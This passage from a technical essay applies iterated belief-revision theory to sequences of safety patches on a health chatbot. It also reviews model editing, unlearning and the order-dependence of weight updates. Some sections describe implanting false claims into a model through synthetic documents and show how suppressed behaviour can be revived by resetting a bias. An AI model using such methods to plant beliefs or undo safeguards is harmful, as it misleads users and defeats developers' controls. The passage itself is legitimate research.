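| C1 | If $B\vDash A$, then $\mathrm{Bel}(\Psi*A*B)=\mathrm{Bel}(\Psi*B)$ | If the later correction implies the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference. | Possibilities where $A$ is true keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If $B\vDash\neg A$, then $\mathrm{Bel}(\Psi*A*B)=\mathrm{Bel}(\Psi*B)$ | If the later correction contradicts the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference. | Possibilities where $A$ is false keep their order among themselves. |
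| C3 | If $A\in\mathrm{Bel}(\Psi*B)$, then $A\in\mathrm{Bel}(\Psi*A*B)$ | If $B$ alone would lead the agent to believe $A$, it also believes $A$ after accepting $A$ and then $B$. | An $A$-possibility that was more plausible than a not-$A$ possibility stays more plausible. |
| C4 | If $\neg A\notin\mathrm{Bel}(\Psi*B)$, then $\neg A\notin\mathrm{Bel}(\Psi*A*B)$ | If $B$ alone wouldn't make the agent reject $A$, then accepting $A$ first doesn't cause it to reject $A$. | An $A$-possibility that was at least as plausible as a not-$A$ possibility stays at least as plausible. |

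For example, "refuse to give any doses" implies "refuse to give opioid doses". By C1, an engineer who is about to add the general rule gains nothing by adding the opioid rule first.

The postulates apply to epistemic states because, as Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann showed, C2 contradicts AGM if the next revision depends only on what the agent currently believes. Friedman and Halpern point out that the contradiction disappears once the agent also carries an ordering from one revision to the next.

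Under these rules, some pairs of corrections lead to the same beliefs in either order. Lehmann (1998), in *A note on Darwiche and Pearl*, proved from C1 and C3 that if accepting $B$ alone would lead the agent to believe $A$, then accepting $A$ first doesn't change what it believes after accepting $B$. Accepting $A$ afterwards doesn't change its beliefs either, since it already believes $A$.

### Three ways to reorder the possibilities

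The four postulates leave a lot open. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) describes three main methods that satisfy them:

- *Natural revision*, due to Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible $A$-possibilities to the front and leaves everything else in place.
- *Restrained revision* does the same, but also breaks any remaining ties in favour of $A$.
- *Lexicographic revision* moves every $A$-possibility ahead of every other possibility, keeping the old order within each group.

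Suppose the chatbot initially ranks the four policies, from most to least plausible, as neither, $A$ only, $B$ only, and both. This ordering has no ties, so natural and restrained revision give the same results.

| | Natural or restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | neither, $A$ only, $B$ only, both | neither, $A$ only, $B$ only, both |
| After $A$ | $A$ only, neither, $B$ only, both | $A$ only, both, neither, $B$ only |
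| After $A$, then $B$ | $B$ only, $A$ only, neither, both | both, $B$ only, $A$ only, neither |
| After $B$ | $B$ only, neither, $A$ only, both | $B$ only, both, neither, $A$ only |
| After $B$, then $A$ | $A$ only, $B$ only, neither, both | both, $A$ only, $B$ only, neither |

With natural revision, the later patch erases the earlier one. A chatbot that gets the dose patch and then the doctor patch believes it should refuse to pose as a doctor but should give doses. In the reverse order, it believes it should refuse to give doses but should pose as a doctor. This happens even though the two rules are compatible and all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates hold at every step. The postulates don't prevent it because $B$ implies neither $A$ nor "not $A$", and $B$ alone would leave the chatbot rejecting $A$, so none of the conditions in the table applies.

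With lexicographic revision, the chatbot refuses both to give doses and to pose as a doctor in either order, but its second choice depends on the order. Suppose users then complain that it refuses too much, and the company adds a third correction, "not both", which tells it to lift at least one of the two refusals. The chatbot drops whichever refusal was added first, so it gives doses again if the dose patch came first and poses as a doctor again if the doctor patch did. As with the two lamps, its beliefs before the third correction were the same in either order.

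This kind of path dependence is hard to avoid with lexicographic revision. If $B$ comes last, every "$B$ only" possibility ranks above every "$A$ only" possibility, and if $A$ comes last, the reverse is true. The two orders therefore give the same epistemic state only if one correction implies the other.

### Independence

Darwiche and Pearl objected to natural revision with an example about an animal. Someone sees what looks like a bird, then gets a better look and sees that it is red. An expert examines it and says it isn't a bird. The observer should still think the animal is red, but natural revision makes them give up that belief too. If the expert had spoken before the observer saw the colour, natural revision would have left the observer believing that the animal is red and isn't a bird.

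The damage can be much greater in a longer sequence. Friedman and Halpern describe a result of Boutilier's about an agent that receives an input conflicting with its current beliefs. The agent ends up with the beliefs it would have had if it had never received any of the inputs since the last point at which the new one would have caused no conflict. Ten patches might all be working, and an eleventh that conflicts with the fourth could undo the fourth through the tenth.

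Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, trace the problem to how weakly the observer holds a new belief under natural revision. The observer believes that the animal is red, but not that it would still be red if it weren't a bird. The belief about its colour therefore depends on the belief that it is a bird, although nothing the observer saw connects the two.

Their remedy is a postulate called *Independence*, which Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, also proposed:

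$$\text{If }\neg A\notin\mathrm{Bel}(\Psi*B),\text{ then }A\in\mathrm{Bel}(\Psi*A*B)$$

Independence requires that if $B$ alone wouldn't make the agent reject $A$, then the agent still believes $A$ after revising by $A$ and then by $B$. In terms of the ordering, if an $A$-possibility was at least as plausible as a not-$A$ possibility, revising by $A$ must make it strictly more plausible than the other. Restrained and lexicographic revision satisfy Independence, but natural revision doesn't.

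Independence preserves the belief that the animal is red, because learning that it isn't a bird would not by itself suggest that it isn't red. It doesn't protect the earlier dose patch, because the doctor patch alone would leave the chatbot believing that it should give doses. The condition for Independence is therefore not met, and restrained revision can drop the dose patch. Developers most need Independence when the original model was firmly committed to the behaviour that the first patch stopped, but that is also when it protects the patch least.

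### Recalcitrance

Abhaya Nayak and colleagues proposed a much stronger postulate, *Recalcitrance*:

$$\text{If }A\wedge B\text{ is consistent, then }A\in\mathrm{Bel}(\Psi*A*B)$$

An earlier correction survives the next one unless the two contradict each other, whatever the agent believed at the start. This requires that accepting $A$ put every $A$-possibility ahead of every not-$A$ possibility, as lexicographic revision does. Over a longer sequence, lexicographic revision is equivalent to reading the corrections from newest to oldest and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. An old correction therefore survives any number of later ones unless the later ones that were kept jointly rule it out.

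Booth and Meyer's results also show when order changes the agent's beliefs. They say that $A$ and $B$ *counteract* when each alone would make the agent reject the other. The first two rows below follow from their formula for restrained revision and their variant of it for lexicographic revision, and the third follows from the definition of natural revision.

| Method | The two orders give different beliefs when |
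|---|---|
| Lexicographic | $A$ and $B$ contradict each other |
| Restrained | $A$ and $B$ counteract |
| Natural | $A$ and $B$ counteract, or one order repeats the red-animal case: $B$ alone would make the agent reject $A$, while $A$ alone would leave it undecided about $B$ (or the same with $A$ and $B$ swapped) |

The dose and doctor patches counteract but don't contradict each other, so their order affects what the chatbot believes straight after the two patches if it uses restrained revision, but not if it uses lexicographic revision.

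This seems a strong argument for Recalcitrance, but Booth and Meyer think Recalcitrance gives the agent's existing state too little influence. In their example, a visitor to a wildlife park can see that a distant creature is red. A local says that if it's red, it's a bird. The creature comes closer and is clearly not a bird. The local's rule is logically consistent with "not a bird", so Recalcitrance requires the visitor to keep both and conclude that the creature isn't red, when it would be more sensible to doubt the local.

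The same thing could happen to the chatbot. Suppose it correctly gives first-aid advice. One patch requires it to recommend an ambulance whenever it gives such advice. After complaints from people with bruises, another patch forbids it from ever recommending an ambulance. The chatbot can obey both patches only by giving no first-aid advice, so under lexicographic revision it would stop giving any. Restrained revision would keep the advice and drop the first patch. Recalcitrance preserves both patches here but causes collateral damage, the loss of correct advice.

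Jin and Thielscher argue that Recalcitrance suits only an agent with complete confidence in its new information. A developer may well want a model to treat patches as that reliable. But the ambulance rules show that this confidence must also cover how the patches combine, and whoever wrote the second patch may not have known about the first.

Other cases favour Recalcitrance. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, a detective believes that either John or Mary committed a murder, but not both. Persuasive evidence arrives against John, then equally persuasive evidence against Mary. Restrained revision makes the detective conclude that only Mary did it, while Darwiche and Pearl think the detective should conclude that both did. In both this case and the wildlife park example, the starting belief is consistent with each new piece of information but not with the two together. People want to keep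 the starting belief in one case and drop it in the other, so logical structure alone can't determine the right revision. The right revision depends on how far each piece of information deserves trust.

### Should the newest correction win?

All the methods so far satisfy Success, so the agent always accepts the latest correction. This makes sense if the world is changing. In *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update*, Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) distinguish *revision*, which concerns a static world, from *update*, which concerns a changing one. If a company used to forbid dose information and now permits it, the agent should follow the newer instruction because the older one is out of date.

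The newer instruction needn't cancel the older one completely. In *On Properties of Update Sequences Based on Causal Rejection*, Eiter, Fink and colleagues study programs made of logical rules, in which a newer rule overrides an older one only where both apply and conflict. If "refuse to give doses" comes first and "give doses to verified nurses" comes later, the chatbot would answer verified nurses and still refuse everyone else.

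But many patches don't reflect a change of policy. The company may have wanted both refusals all along, and dealt with doses first only because that complaint arrived first. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue that the order of arrival doesn't matter in such cases. If three friends leave messages about a party you missed, it doesn't matter which you hear first. Historians sometimes give more weight to the older of two reports, because its author was closer to the event.

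They propose giving each piece of information a level of reliability, including the agent's original beliefs. The agent starts with the most reliable level and works down, and nothing at a lower level may make it disbelieve what it has accepted from higher ones. In the wildlife park, "it's red" would rank above the local's rule, so the visitor would drop the rule. In the murder case, "only one of them did it" could rank below the evidence, and the detective would then blame both.

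Ordinary iterated revision is the special case of merging in which newer information is treated as more reliable. Delgrande and colleagues show that Recalcitrance, Independence, C1, C3 and C4 all follow from their conditions on merging, so these postulates can be justified without appealing to time.

A chatbot developer could rank a patch about overdoses above one about tone. The developer could then add the patches in any order, because the result depends only on the patches and their ranks. However, a new patch might rank between earlier ones, so the system has to store each patch separately, along with its rank.

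### One correction or two

C2 doesn't follow from the conditions that Delgrande and colleagues propose, and it is the most disputed of the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez gave a counterexample about an electric circuit. Someone with no information about the circuit learns that its adder and its multiplier are both working, and later learns that the adder is broken. There seems to be no reason to stop believing that the multiplier works. But "the adder is broken" contradicts "both are working", so C2 requires the person to drop that belief too, as if the first message had never arrived.

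This affects whether engineers should combine two rules into one patch. Suppose they give the chatbot the single correction "$A$ and $B$", and it uses lexicographic revision. Its ordering becomes both, neither, $A$ only, $B$ only. If the company later withdraws the doctor rule by adding the correction "not $B$", the chatbot refuses neither request, so the dose rule is lost too. If the engineers had added $A$ and $B$ as separate patches, in either order, the chatbot would still refuse to give doses. The combined patch and the separate patches produce the same beliefs at first, so batch equivalence seems to hold, but they lead to different beliefs once "not $B$" is added.

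Aravanis et al. (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, found a more general conflict. The Darwiche–Pearl postulates are inconsistent with Rohit Parikh's principle that new information about one subject shouldn't disturb beliefs about an unrelated subject, and so is Independence. A developer who wants corrections to leave unrelated topics unchanged therefore can't also have all of these rules for sequences.

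Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, offer a way to accept several corrections together without fusing them into one sentence. The agent works out the ordering that each correction would produce on its own, merges these orderings with the TeamQueue method that they also use for contraction, and then revises the merged ordering by the conjunction. If the chatbot uses lexicographic revision for the individual corrections and natural revision for the final step, the dose and doctor rules give

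$$\text{both}\;\prec\;\{A\text{ only},\,B\text{ only}\}\;\prec\;\text{neither}$$

where $\prec$ means "is more plausible than" and the braces mark a tie. If the company now withdraws the doctor rule, the dose rule stays. If it says "not both", the chatbot believes that it should refuse exactly one of the two, but has no view about which. That seems right, since nobody has told it which rule matters more.

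Chandler and Booth add that when two corrections are made jointly and one is later lost, the other shouldn't always survive. If a friend has wired the circuit so that the adder works if and only if the multiplier does, someone who learns that one is broken should conclude that the other is too.

### Contradictory corrections

Some patches contradict each other. For example, a company might tell its chatbot to refuse to give doses, and a different team might later tell it to give them. If the chatbot satisfies Success, meaning that it always accepts the latest correction, it ends up giving doses in this order and refusing in the reverse order. The two results must differ because no consistent belief set can contain both $A$ and "not $A$". So no method can always accept the latest correction, stay consistent, and never depend on order.

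One way to prevent order from mattering is to rule out contradictions. Friedman and Halpern describe an agent that treats everything it observes as knowledge, so accepting $A$ and then $B$ always gives it the same beliefs as accepting "$A$ and $B$". But this agent can never observe something that contradicts its earlier observations. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* also mentions *irrevocable revision*, which keeps every earlier input after every later one. An agent that revised its beliefs this way would have inconsistent beliefs if it accepted both the Monday and the Thursday instruction.

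Another option is to give up Success and merge the corrections with equal priority, as Konieczny and Pino Pérez do in their work on belief merging. In one version, the agent finds every consistent set of corrections that would become inconsistent if another were added, and believes only what follows from each of these sets. With $A$, $B$ and "not both", these sets are the three pairs, because any two of the corrections are consistent but all three together are not. Each pair implies that the chatbot should refuse at least one of the requests, so the agent believes this but not that it should refuse exactly one. If "not both" has a higher rank than the other two, the agent does believe that the chatbot should refuse exactly one.

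Merging "refuse to give doses" with "give doses" at the same rank leaves neither instruction in force. A person weighing testimony can reasonably suspend judgement in this way, but a chatbot still has to respond when a user asks how much ibuprofen to take. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority, which could be the newer rule, the one from the more senior team, or the more specific one. Delgrande and colleagues also discuss a version of merging that counts repeated items, so that two requests for a refusal would outweigh one request for an answer. Of these methods, only favouring the newer rule depends on the order in which the patches arrive.

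### Uncertain corrections

Probabilities show the same trade-off between order-independence and Success. Strict conditioning, in which the agent becomes certain of what it learns, commutes as long as the pieces of evidence are compatible, because learning $A$ and $B$ in either order gives the probabilities conditional on "$A$ and $B$". Richard Jeffrey's rule allows less certain inputs. It sets the probability of $A$ to a chosen value and leaves the probabilities conditional on $A$, and on "not $A$", unchanged. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 50% chance on each of today and tomorrow, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the two days will be alike. If she sets today to 80% and then tomorrow to 50%, today falls back to about 72%. In the reverse order, today ends at 80% and tomorrow at 68%. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved that, when every combination of the two propositions is possible,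 two such inputs commute exactly when applying either one leaves the probability of the other's proposition unchanged. Hartry Field and Carl Wagner avoided the problem by defining an input as a change in the odds instead of a final probability. If each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, the order makes no difference, because multiplication commutes.

Patches that each multiplied the odds of refusal by a fixed factor would have the same combined effect in any order, but they wouldn't guarantee any particular result. If a chatbot refuses one in a thousand requests for dosage information, multiplying its odds of refusal by 50 would still leave it answering more than 95% of them.

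## Can rules for rational belief change be applied to a language model?

The theorems about belief change apply to an agent with a belief set closed under logical consequence. A language model doesn't have an explicit belief set, but the postulates might still serve as criteria for a good sequence of patches.

### The case for the yardstick

The AGM postulates can be useful even if real agents don't always obey them. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, treat them as norms and point out that exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, so no large system is likely to follow them perfectly. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, goes further and says that any real change of mind that breaks a postulate is irrational. That seems too strong for the Recovery postulate, which the reader who learned about Cleopatra's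 children from a novel could reasonably break.

Some of the proofs also need very little logic. The proof that removed beliefs stay removed doesn't require closure, so it would still work if $K$ were a list of the harmful prompts that the chatbot answers. But for a network, Inclusion is an empirical claim and nearly equivalent to preservation. The postulates therefore can't guarantee that a patch will last, though they help describe what went wrong if it doesn't.

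Some evidence also suggests that the most capable models behave as if they had beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which involved deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the model's answers to infer a single number for each case, its "degree of belief", and then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

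Similarly, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem when they read new evidence in a prompt. But a patch changes the weights, and a model that handles evidence well in conversation may not stay coherent after that change. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation, but that probabilities collected in separate conversations often break basic rules, including the rule that two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. This is relevant to patch tests because they usually put each question in a new conversation.

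### Twelve problems with model editing

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed case against treating edits as belief changes. They argue that model editing shares the goals of belief revision and so faces the same unsolved problems, and they list twelve challenges.

Five of the problems concern what an edited model should do. What follows from a new fact depends on background beliefs, and developers rarely know what a model's background beliefs are. A new fact may also be compatible with many different worlds. If Obama and Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. Logicians would use the agent's ordering of possibilities to settle this, but nobody knows the model's ordering. Extreme edits are harder still, because developers may want to be able to correct any belief,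 but no one can say what else would be true if the moon were made of cheese. Edits also lack context. "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, so it's unclear whether the model should accept it or resist it, as it should resist a user's false claim. Finally, working out every consequence takes computing time that an agent might better use for its task.

Three more challenges are about writing tests. Experts could reasonably disagree about the answers to some questions, such as how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous. Other test items are too vague to be true or false, such as "Los Angeles is known for its food", which one dataset labels false. Finally, most tests replace a truth with a falsehood, but developers usually want to correct errors, and earlier research found that correcting errors is harder.

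The last four concern whether there is a belief to edit at all. A model trained on the writing of many people may be more like a simulator of many speakers, and an edit might reach only some of them. Or it may be more like a database, which the people who fill it must keep consistent. Even if a model has beliefs, learning to predict text from a fixed collection doesn't teach it to revise them, so a few more steps of similar training may not produce a rational revision. A model can also express confidence in two ways, through the probability it gives an answer or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change one without the other.

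For refusal patches, the problems about correct answers are less serious, because the company decides what its chatbot should refuse. The problem of many speakers is just as serious, because a patch might work when the chatbot answers as itself but fail when a user asks it to play a retired pharmacist.

### An edited model and an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues then built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right response to an edit. They took 100,000 facts from the public database Wikidata and made some depend on others. For example, a person's probable occupation depended on where they had studied. From these facts they generated a text of 204 million tokens, which included some deliberately false sentences and some containing "and", "or" and "not". They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on this text alone, and it memorised more than 90% of the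 facts.

For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. It counts sentences, so the probability that someone attended a given school is proportional to one plus the number of sentences that place them there. It then finds the probability of an occupation by averaging over schools:

$$P(\text{job})=\sum_{\text{school}}P(\text{job}\mid\text{school})\,P(\text{school})$$

An edit counts as 1,000 new sentences, or as just enough new sentences to make the new fact at least 95% probable. The researchers made the corresponding edits to the language model by fine-tuning it, with only a small, restricted change to some of its weight matrices. They also wrote 5,000 test cases.

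In one case, an edit changed the place where Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. In the Bayesian model, this changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but didn't change the occupation. It also didn't accept the sentence saying it was *true* that she had studied there.

The table shows how often the language model's answers matched the Bayesian model's for edits that should have changed a second fact about the same subject.

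| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The second fact, whose answer should change | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about a different subject | 91% | 90% |

The edits corrected the answers to the questions they targeted and did not affect other subjects, but they almost never changed the answer to a question that depended on the edited fact. A patched chatbot could fail in the same way if it refused to state the maximum dose of ibuprofen but still told a user whether twelve tablets would exceed it.

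The model was already incoherent before any edit. The probabilities it gave to a statement and to the claim that the statement is true differed from what logic requires by 0.40 on average, and editing raised this to 0.52. The errors for "and", "or" and "not" were also substantial beforehand and hardly changed after editing. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their small model lacks some basic logical skills and that a larger one might do better. They evaluated each edit on its own, so the experiment doesn't show how a later edit would affect an earlier one.

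### Tests on larger models

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost a thousand times larger. They implanted 24 false claims, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and checked whether the model used them in related tasks. For example, they might ask it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

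AlphaEdit, which edits weight matrices directly, did poorly on every measure. The researchers had much more success by fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The false claim then often affected related answers, and usually survived four rounds of argument with another model. So the failure that Hase and colleagues found depends partly on how the developer makes the change. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests that direct editing is weak because it finds the easiest way to produce the wanted output, which can be a shortcut rather than a change in meaning.

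Even the better method didn't always produce coherent beliefs. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. In most of these experiments the researchers implanted only a single claim, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when claims are implanted in sequence.

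Tests of logical consequences also depend on choosing the right consequences. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) uses a rule that spouses share a nationality. By that rule, an edit to Valerie Hobson's citizenship should also change the model's answer about her husband's. But many couples have different nationalities, so a model that kept its answer about the husband might be reasoning well.

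### Suppressing an answer and giving up a belief

An AGM contraction removes a belief, but many patches only keep the model from producing text that states it. The belief can still affect other outputs, just as a doctor who keeps a diagnosis secret will still act on it when she writes a prescription.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use "unlearning" only when the aim is a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data to be forgotten. They use other names for making an answer less probable, scrambling the model's internal representations, overwriting one answer with another, training the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs. Any of these can make a model fail a quiz about the forgotten material, but failing the quiz doesn't show that the data no longer influences the model. A low score can count against a method,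 because a model retrained without that data might still get some answers partly right.

Even exact unlearning differs from contraction. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France, but keeps one text that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and another that places it in the French capital. A model retrained on the remaining text could still infer that Paris is the capital, and exact unlearning would allow this. The Success postulate rules it out, because a contraction must give up enough supporting beliefs that the removed one no longer follows.

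*Hidden not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows the difference between suppression and removal in networks small enough to inspect. Each network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along the same axis. The researchers trained 100 such networks to stop reporting B while holding the compression step fixed. Afterwards, the B output scored 0.505 at distinguishing inputs with B from inputs without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then reset a single number, the bias that controls how strong a signal must be to produce an output, and the score rose to 0.815.

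When the researchers let the compression step change at the same rate as the rest of the network, resetting the bias no longer brought B back. The accuracy of a simple classifier for detecting B from the compressed numbers also fell to near chance, though more flexible classifiers could still detect traces. So when a network doesn't produce B, the information about B may be almost intact or mostly gone. This matters for preservation because, if the information is almost intact, a later patch that happened to move the bias could bring B back.

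Removing one feature can damage another. Deleting B's direction from the compressed numbers more than doubled the error on A, because the two features share an axis, while suppressing B at the output did not harm A. In language models, *SoK* (2025) describes suppression as more practical, since true removal often means changing all the weights and is hard to guarantee. But suppression can be superficial. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that standard unlearning mainly suppressed the phrasing of an answer and left the fact largely intact.

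### Training as a series of belief changes

One line of research tries to connect the two subjects by describing training as belief change. In *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, Aravanis (2025) considers feed-forward networks with binary inputs and a single output, which he rounds to 0 or 1. He treats each possible input as a possible world. The network's belief set contains whatever is true in all the worlds where it outputs 1, so a training step that changes some outputs also changes the belief set.

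Aravanis proves that if the network's output for each input, which is either 0 or 1, changes at most once during training, then each step is equivalent to a lexicographic revision followed by a *moderate contraction*. Moderate contraction is a similar method for removing beliefs, and it satisfies contraction versions of the Darwiche–Pearl postulates.

This condition severely limits the theorem's use for studying patches. Suppose 1 means "answer" and 0 means "refuse". If the dose patch changes an output from 1 to 0 and the doctor patch changes it back, the condition fails. The theorem therefore assumes that no patch is ever undone, so it can't be used to prove that. Aravanis says that training often meets the condition but isn't guaranteed to.

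The theorem also describes changes only after the fact, because he constructs the sentences to add and remove by comparing the network before and after each step. An earlier theorem of his, which uses cruder operations, covers every possible step without any condition, so knowing that a step can be described as belief change rules out very little. In his two tiny demonstrations, one network learns whether at least two of three inputs are 1, and the other learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 30 images of 100 pixels each. A language model, by contrast, assigns probabilities to thousands of possible tokens after each of an enormous number of prompts.

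### From postulates to tests

A developer can still test a patched model against the postulates one by one. The table applies six of them to the health chatbot.

| Postulate | What should happen | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The behaviour is gone. | After the dose patch, ask for doses directly and indirectly. |
| Inclusion | A later patch doesn't bring it back. | Ask the same questions again after the doctor patch. |
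| Vacuity | Patching an absent behaviour changes nothing. | Apply the dose patch to a model that already refuses to give doses, and compare its other answers before and after. |
| Extensionality | Rewording the patch changes nothing. | Have two engineers write training examples for the same rule, and compare the resulting models. |
| Recalcitrance | Compatible patches both survive. | Apply the dose and doctor patches in each order, and test both refusals. |
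| Recovery | Restoring the item restores everything lost with it. | Teach the model one deleted fact again, and see whether other lost facts return. |

Closure isn't in the table because a failure of closure after a patch wouldn't show that the patch caused it. The model may have been incoherent before anyone patched it, as the one trained by Hase and colleagues was.

The tests need a threshold, because an AGM agent either holds a belief or doesn't, while a chatbot might give a dose in 0.5% of its replies. If the company counts anything under 1% as gone, a later patch that raises the rate from 0.5% to 0.9% passes the Inclusion test, though it nearly doubles the failure rate. Reporting the rates themselves would show the increase. A patch meant only to remove a fact would fail the Inclusion test if it replaced the fact with a false claim.

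Extensionality concerns whether rewording a patch changes the resulting model. It is easy to confuse with *generalizability*, a standard measure in model editing, which *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) defines as giving the new answer when someone rewords the question. A model could answer every version of a question consistently and still have turned out differently if another engineer had written the training examples for the same patch.

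Whether a model should pass the Recovery test depends on the purpose of the patch. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* defends some principle of this kind on the grounds that an agent should give up as little as possible, and so keep enough to restore its original state. A company that might later let its chatbot give doses again would want this, so that any first-aid advice lost with them would come back too. But when a patch is meant to delete data, passing the test would be a sign that it had failed. For example, if a hospital has deleted a patient's records from its model, teaching the model the patient's name again shouldn't bring back the diagnosis.

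## Under what conditions do two weight updates commute?

Whether two patches commute depends on how much applying one changes the effect of the other. For small weight changes, there is a formula for this.

### One gradient step for each patch

Fine-tuning works by *gradient descent*. The engineers choose a *loss*, a number that is high when the model does badly on the training examples, and the computer repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose the dose patch (A) and the doctor patch (B) each consist of a single nudge. The formula uses three quantities, all measured on the unpatched model:

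- $g_A$ is the *gradient* of patch A's loss. It has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.
- $H_A$ is the *Hessian*, a table of curvatures. It gives how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes.
- $\eta$ is the step size, a small positive number. A step for patch A subtracts $\eta g_A$ from the weights $w$.

If A goes first, the weights move to $w-\eta g_A$. At this new point the gradient of B's loss is no longer $g_B$. It has changed by roughly the curvature times the distance moved, so it is now about $g_B-\eta H_B g_A$. Subtracting $\eta$ times this gives the final weights, and swapping the letters gives the result of the other order:

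$$w_{AB}\approx w-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2H_Bg_A$$

$$w_{BA}\approx w-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2H_Ag_B$$

The terms in $\eta$ are the same in both orders, so they cancel:

$$w_{AB}-w_{BA}\approx\eta^2\,(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B)$$

Mathematicians call the vector in parentheses a commutator or *Lie bracket*. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) proves that the error in this approximation is at most a constant times $\eta^3$ if the losses are smooth enough.

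For example, suppose a model has a single weight, patch A's loss is $\frac12w^2$ and patch B's loss is $\frac12(w-1)^2$. A pulls the weight towards 0 and B pulls it towards 1. Both curvatures are 1 and the gradients are $w$ and $w-1$, so the bracket is 1. With $\eta=0.1$, the weight ends up 0.01 higher if B comes last. If the weight started between 0 and 1, it ends up closer to the later patch's target than it would in the reverse order.

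The leading difference vanishes when $H_Bg_A=H_Ag_B$. In the simplest case, both sides are zero because neither patch's step changes the other's gradient. This happens if the two losses depend on different weights.

Two updates can fail to commute even when their gradients are perpendicular. Suppose a model has weights $(1,0)$, A's loss is $w_1$ and B's loss is $w_1w_2$. The gradients at that point are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so each patch would move a different weight. But B changes $w_2$ by $-\eta w_1$, and A reduces $w_1$. The second weight therefore ends at $-\eta(1-\eta)$ if A goes first and at $-\eta$ if B goes first.

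A bracket of zero doesn't guarantee exact agreement either. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) point out in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* that it removes only the largest term in the difference between the two orders, and smaller terms may remain.

### How the difference grows

Real patches take many steps. Moving $k$ steps of B ahead of $k$ steps of A takes $k^2$ swaps of neighbouring steps, and each swap contributes about $\eta^2$ times the bracket to the difference between the two orders. While the patches are short, doubling the length of both therefore roughly quadruples that difference.

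The difference between the two orders eventually levels off. In the one-weight example, it is exactly $(1-0.9^k)^2$ after $k$ steps for each patch, which is 0.01 after one step, 0.42 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. By then the earlier patch has almost no effect, and the weight is almost at the later patch's target.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured how large a training step must be before order matters in seven language models with between 160 million and 7 billion parameters. Using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, they took one step on each of two language tasks in both orders and found the step size at which the gap between the two endpoints reached 10% of the total distance moved. This step size ranged from about 0.00002 to 0.05, and even within one model it could differ by a factor of about 15 between pairs of tasks. When they trained all the weights instead,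 the effect of order was typically four times as large relative to the total change, and in one case 60 times. Developers therefore can't rely on a single step size below which order is safe to ignore.

Testing each patch alone wouldn't show whether their order matters. In 15 of 41 cases, the two orders already differed by 10% at distances where the loss still responded almost linearly to a single update.

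### From weights to behaviour

The bracket also gives the approximate difference in behaviour. If $g_E$ is the gradient of a loss that measures some behaviour, such as giving doses, the two orders differ on that loss by about

$$\eta^2\,g_E\cdot(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B)$$

A large bracket can therefore damage one behaviour but not another. Sweeney used the sign of this expression to predict which of two training orders would give the lower loss on a third dataset. In 1,020 trials with a small Llama model, the prediction was right 93% of the time after one step on each dataset, 81% after 20 steps and 65% after 50, compared with 50% for guessing. The developer could take $E$ to be a behaviour that an earlier patch protects and estimate which order puts it at less risk.

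Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko set a harder test than Sweeney, who predicted only which order would work better. They computed the bracket from one sample of examples, made the updates with a second and measured the effects on a third. The predicted direction of the difference was nearly perpendicular to the real one, with a cosine of 0.04 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is perpendicular). When they used the same examples for the prediction and the updates, the cosine was 0.999. Their estimates of the effect's size were also far less accurate than a prediction of no effect. The formula explains an order effect very well when it is computed from the examples used in the updates, but an estimate from other examples can be badly wrong.

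### Training algorithms with a memory

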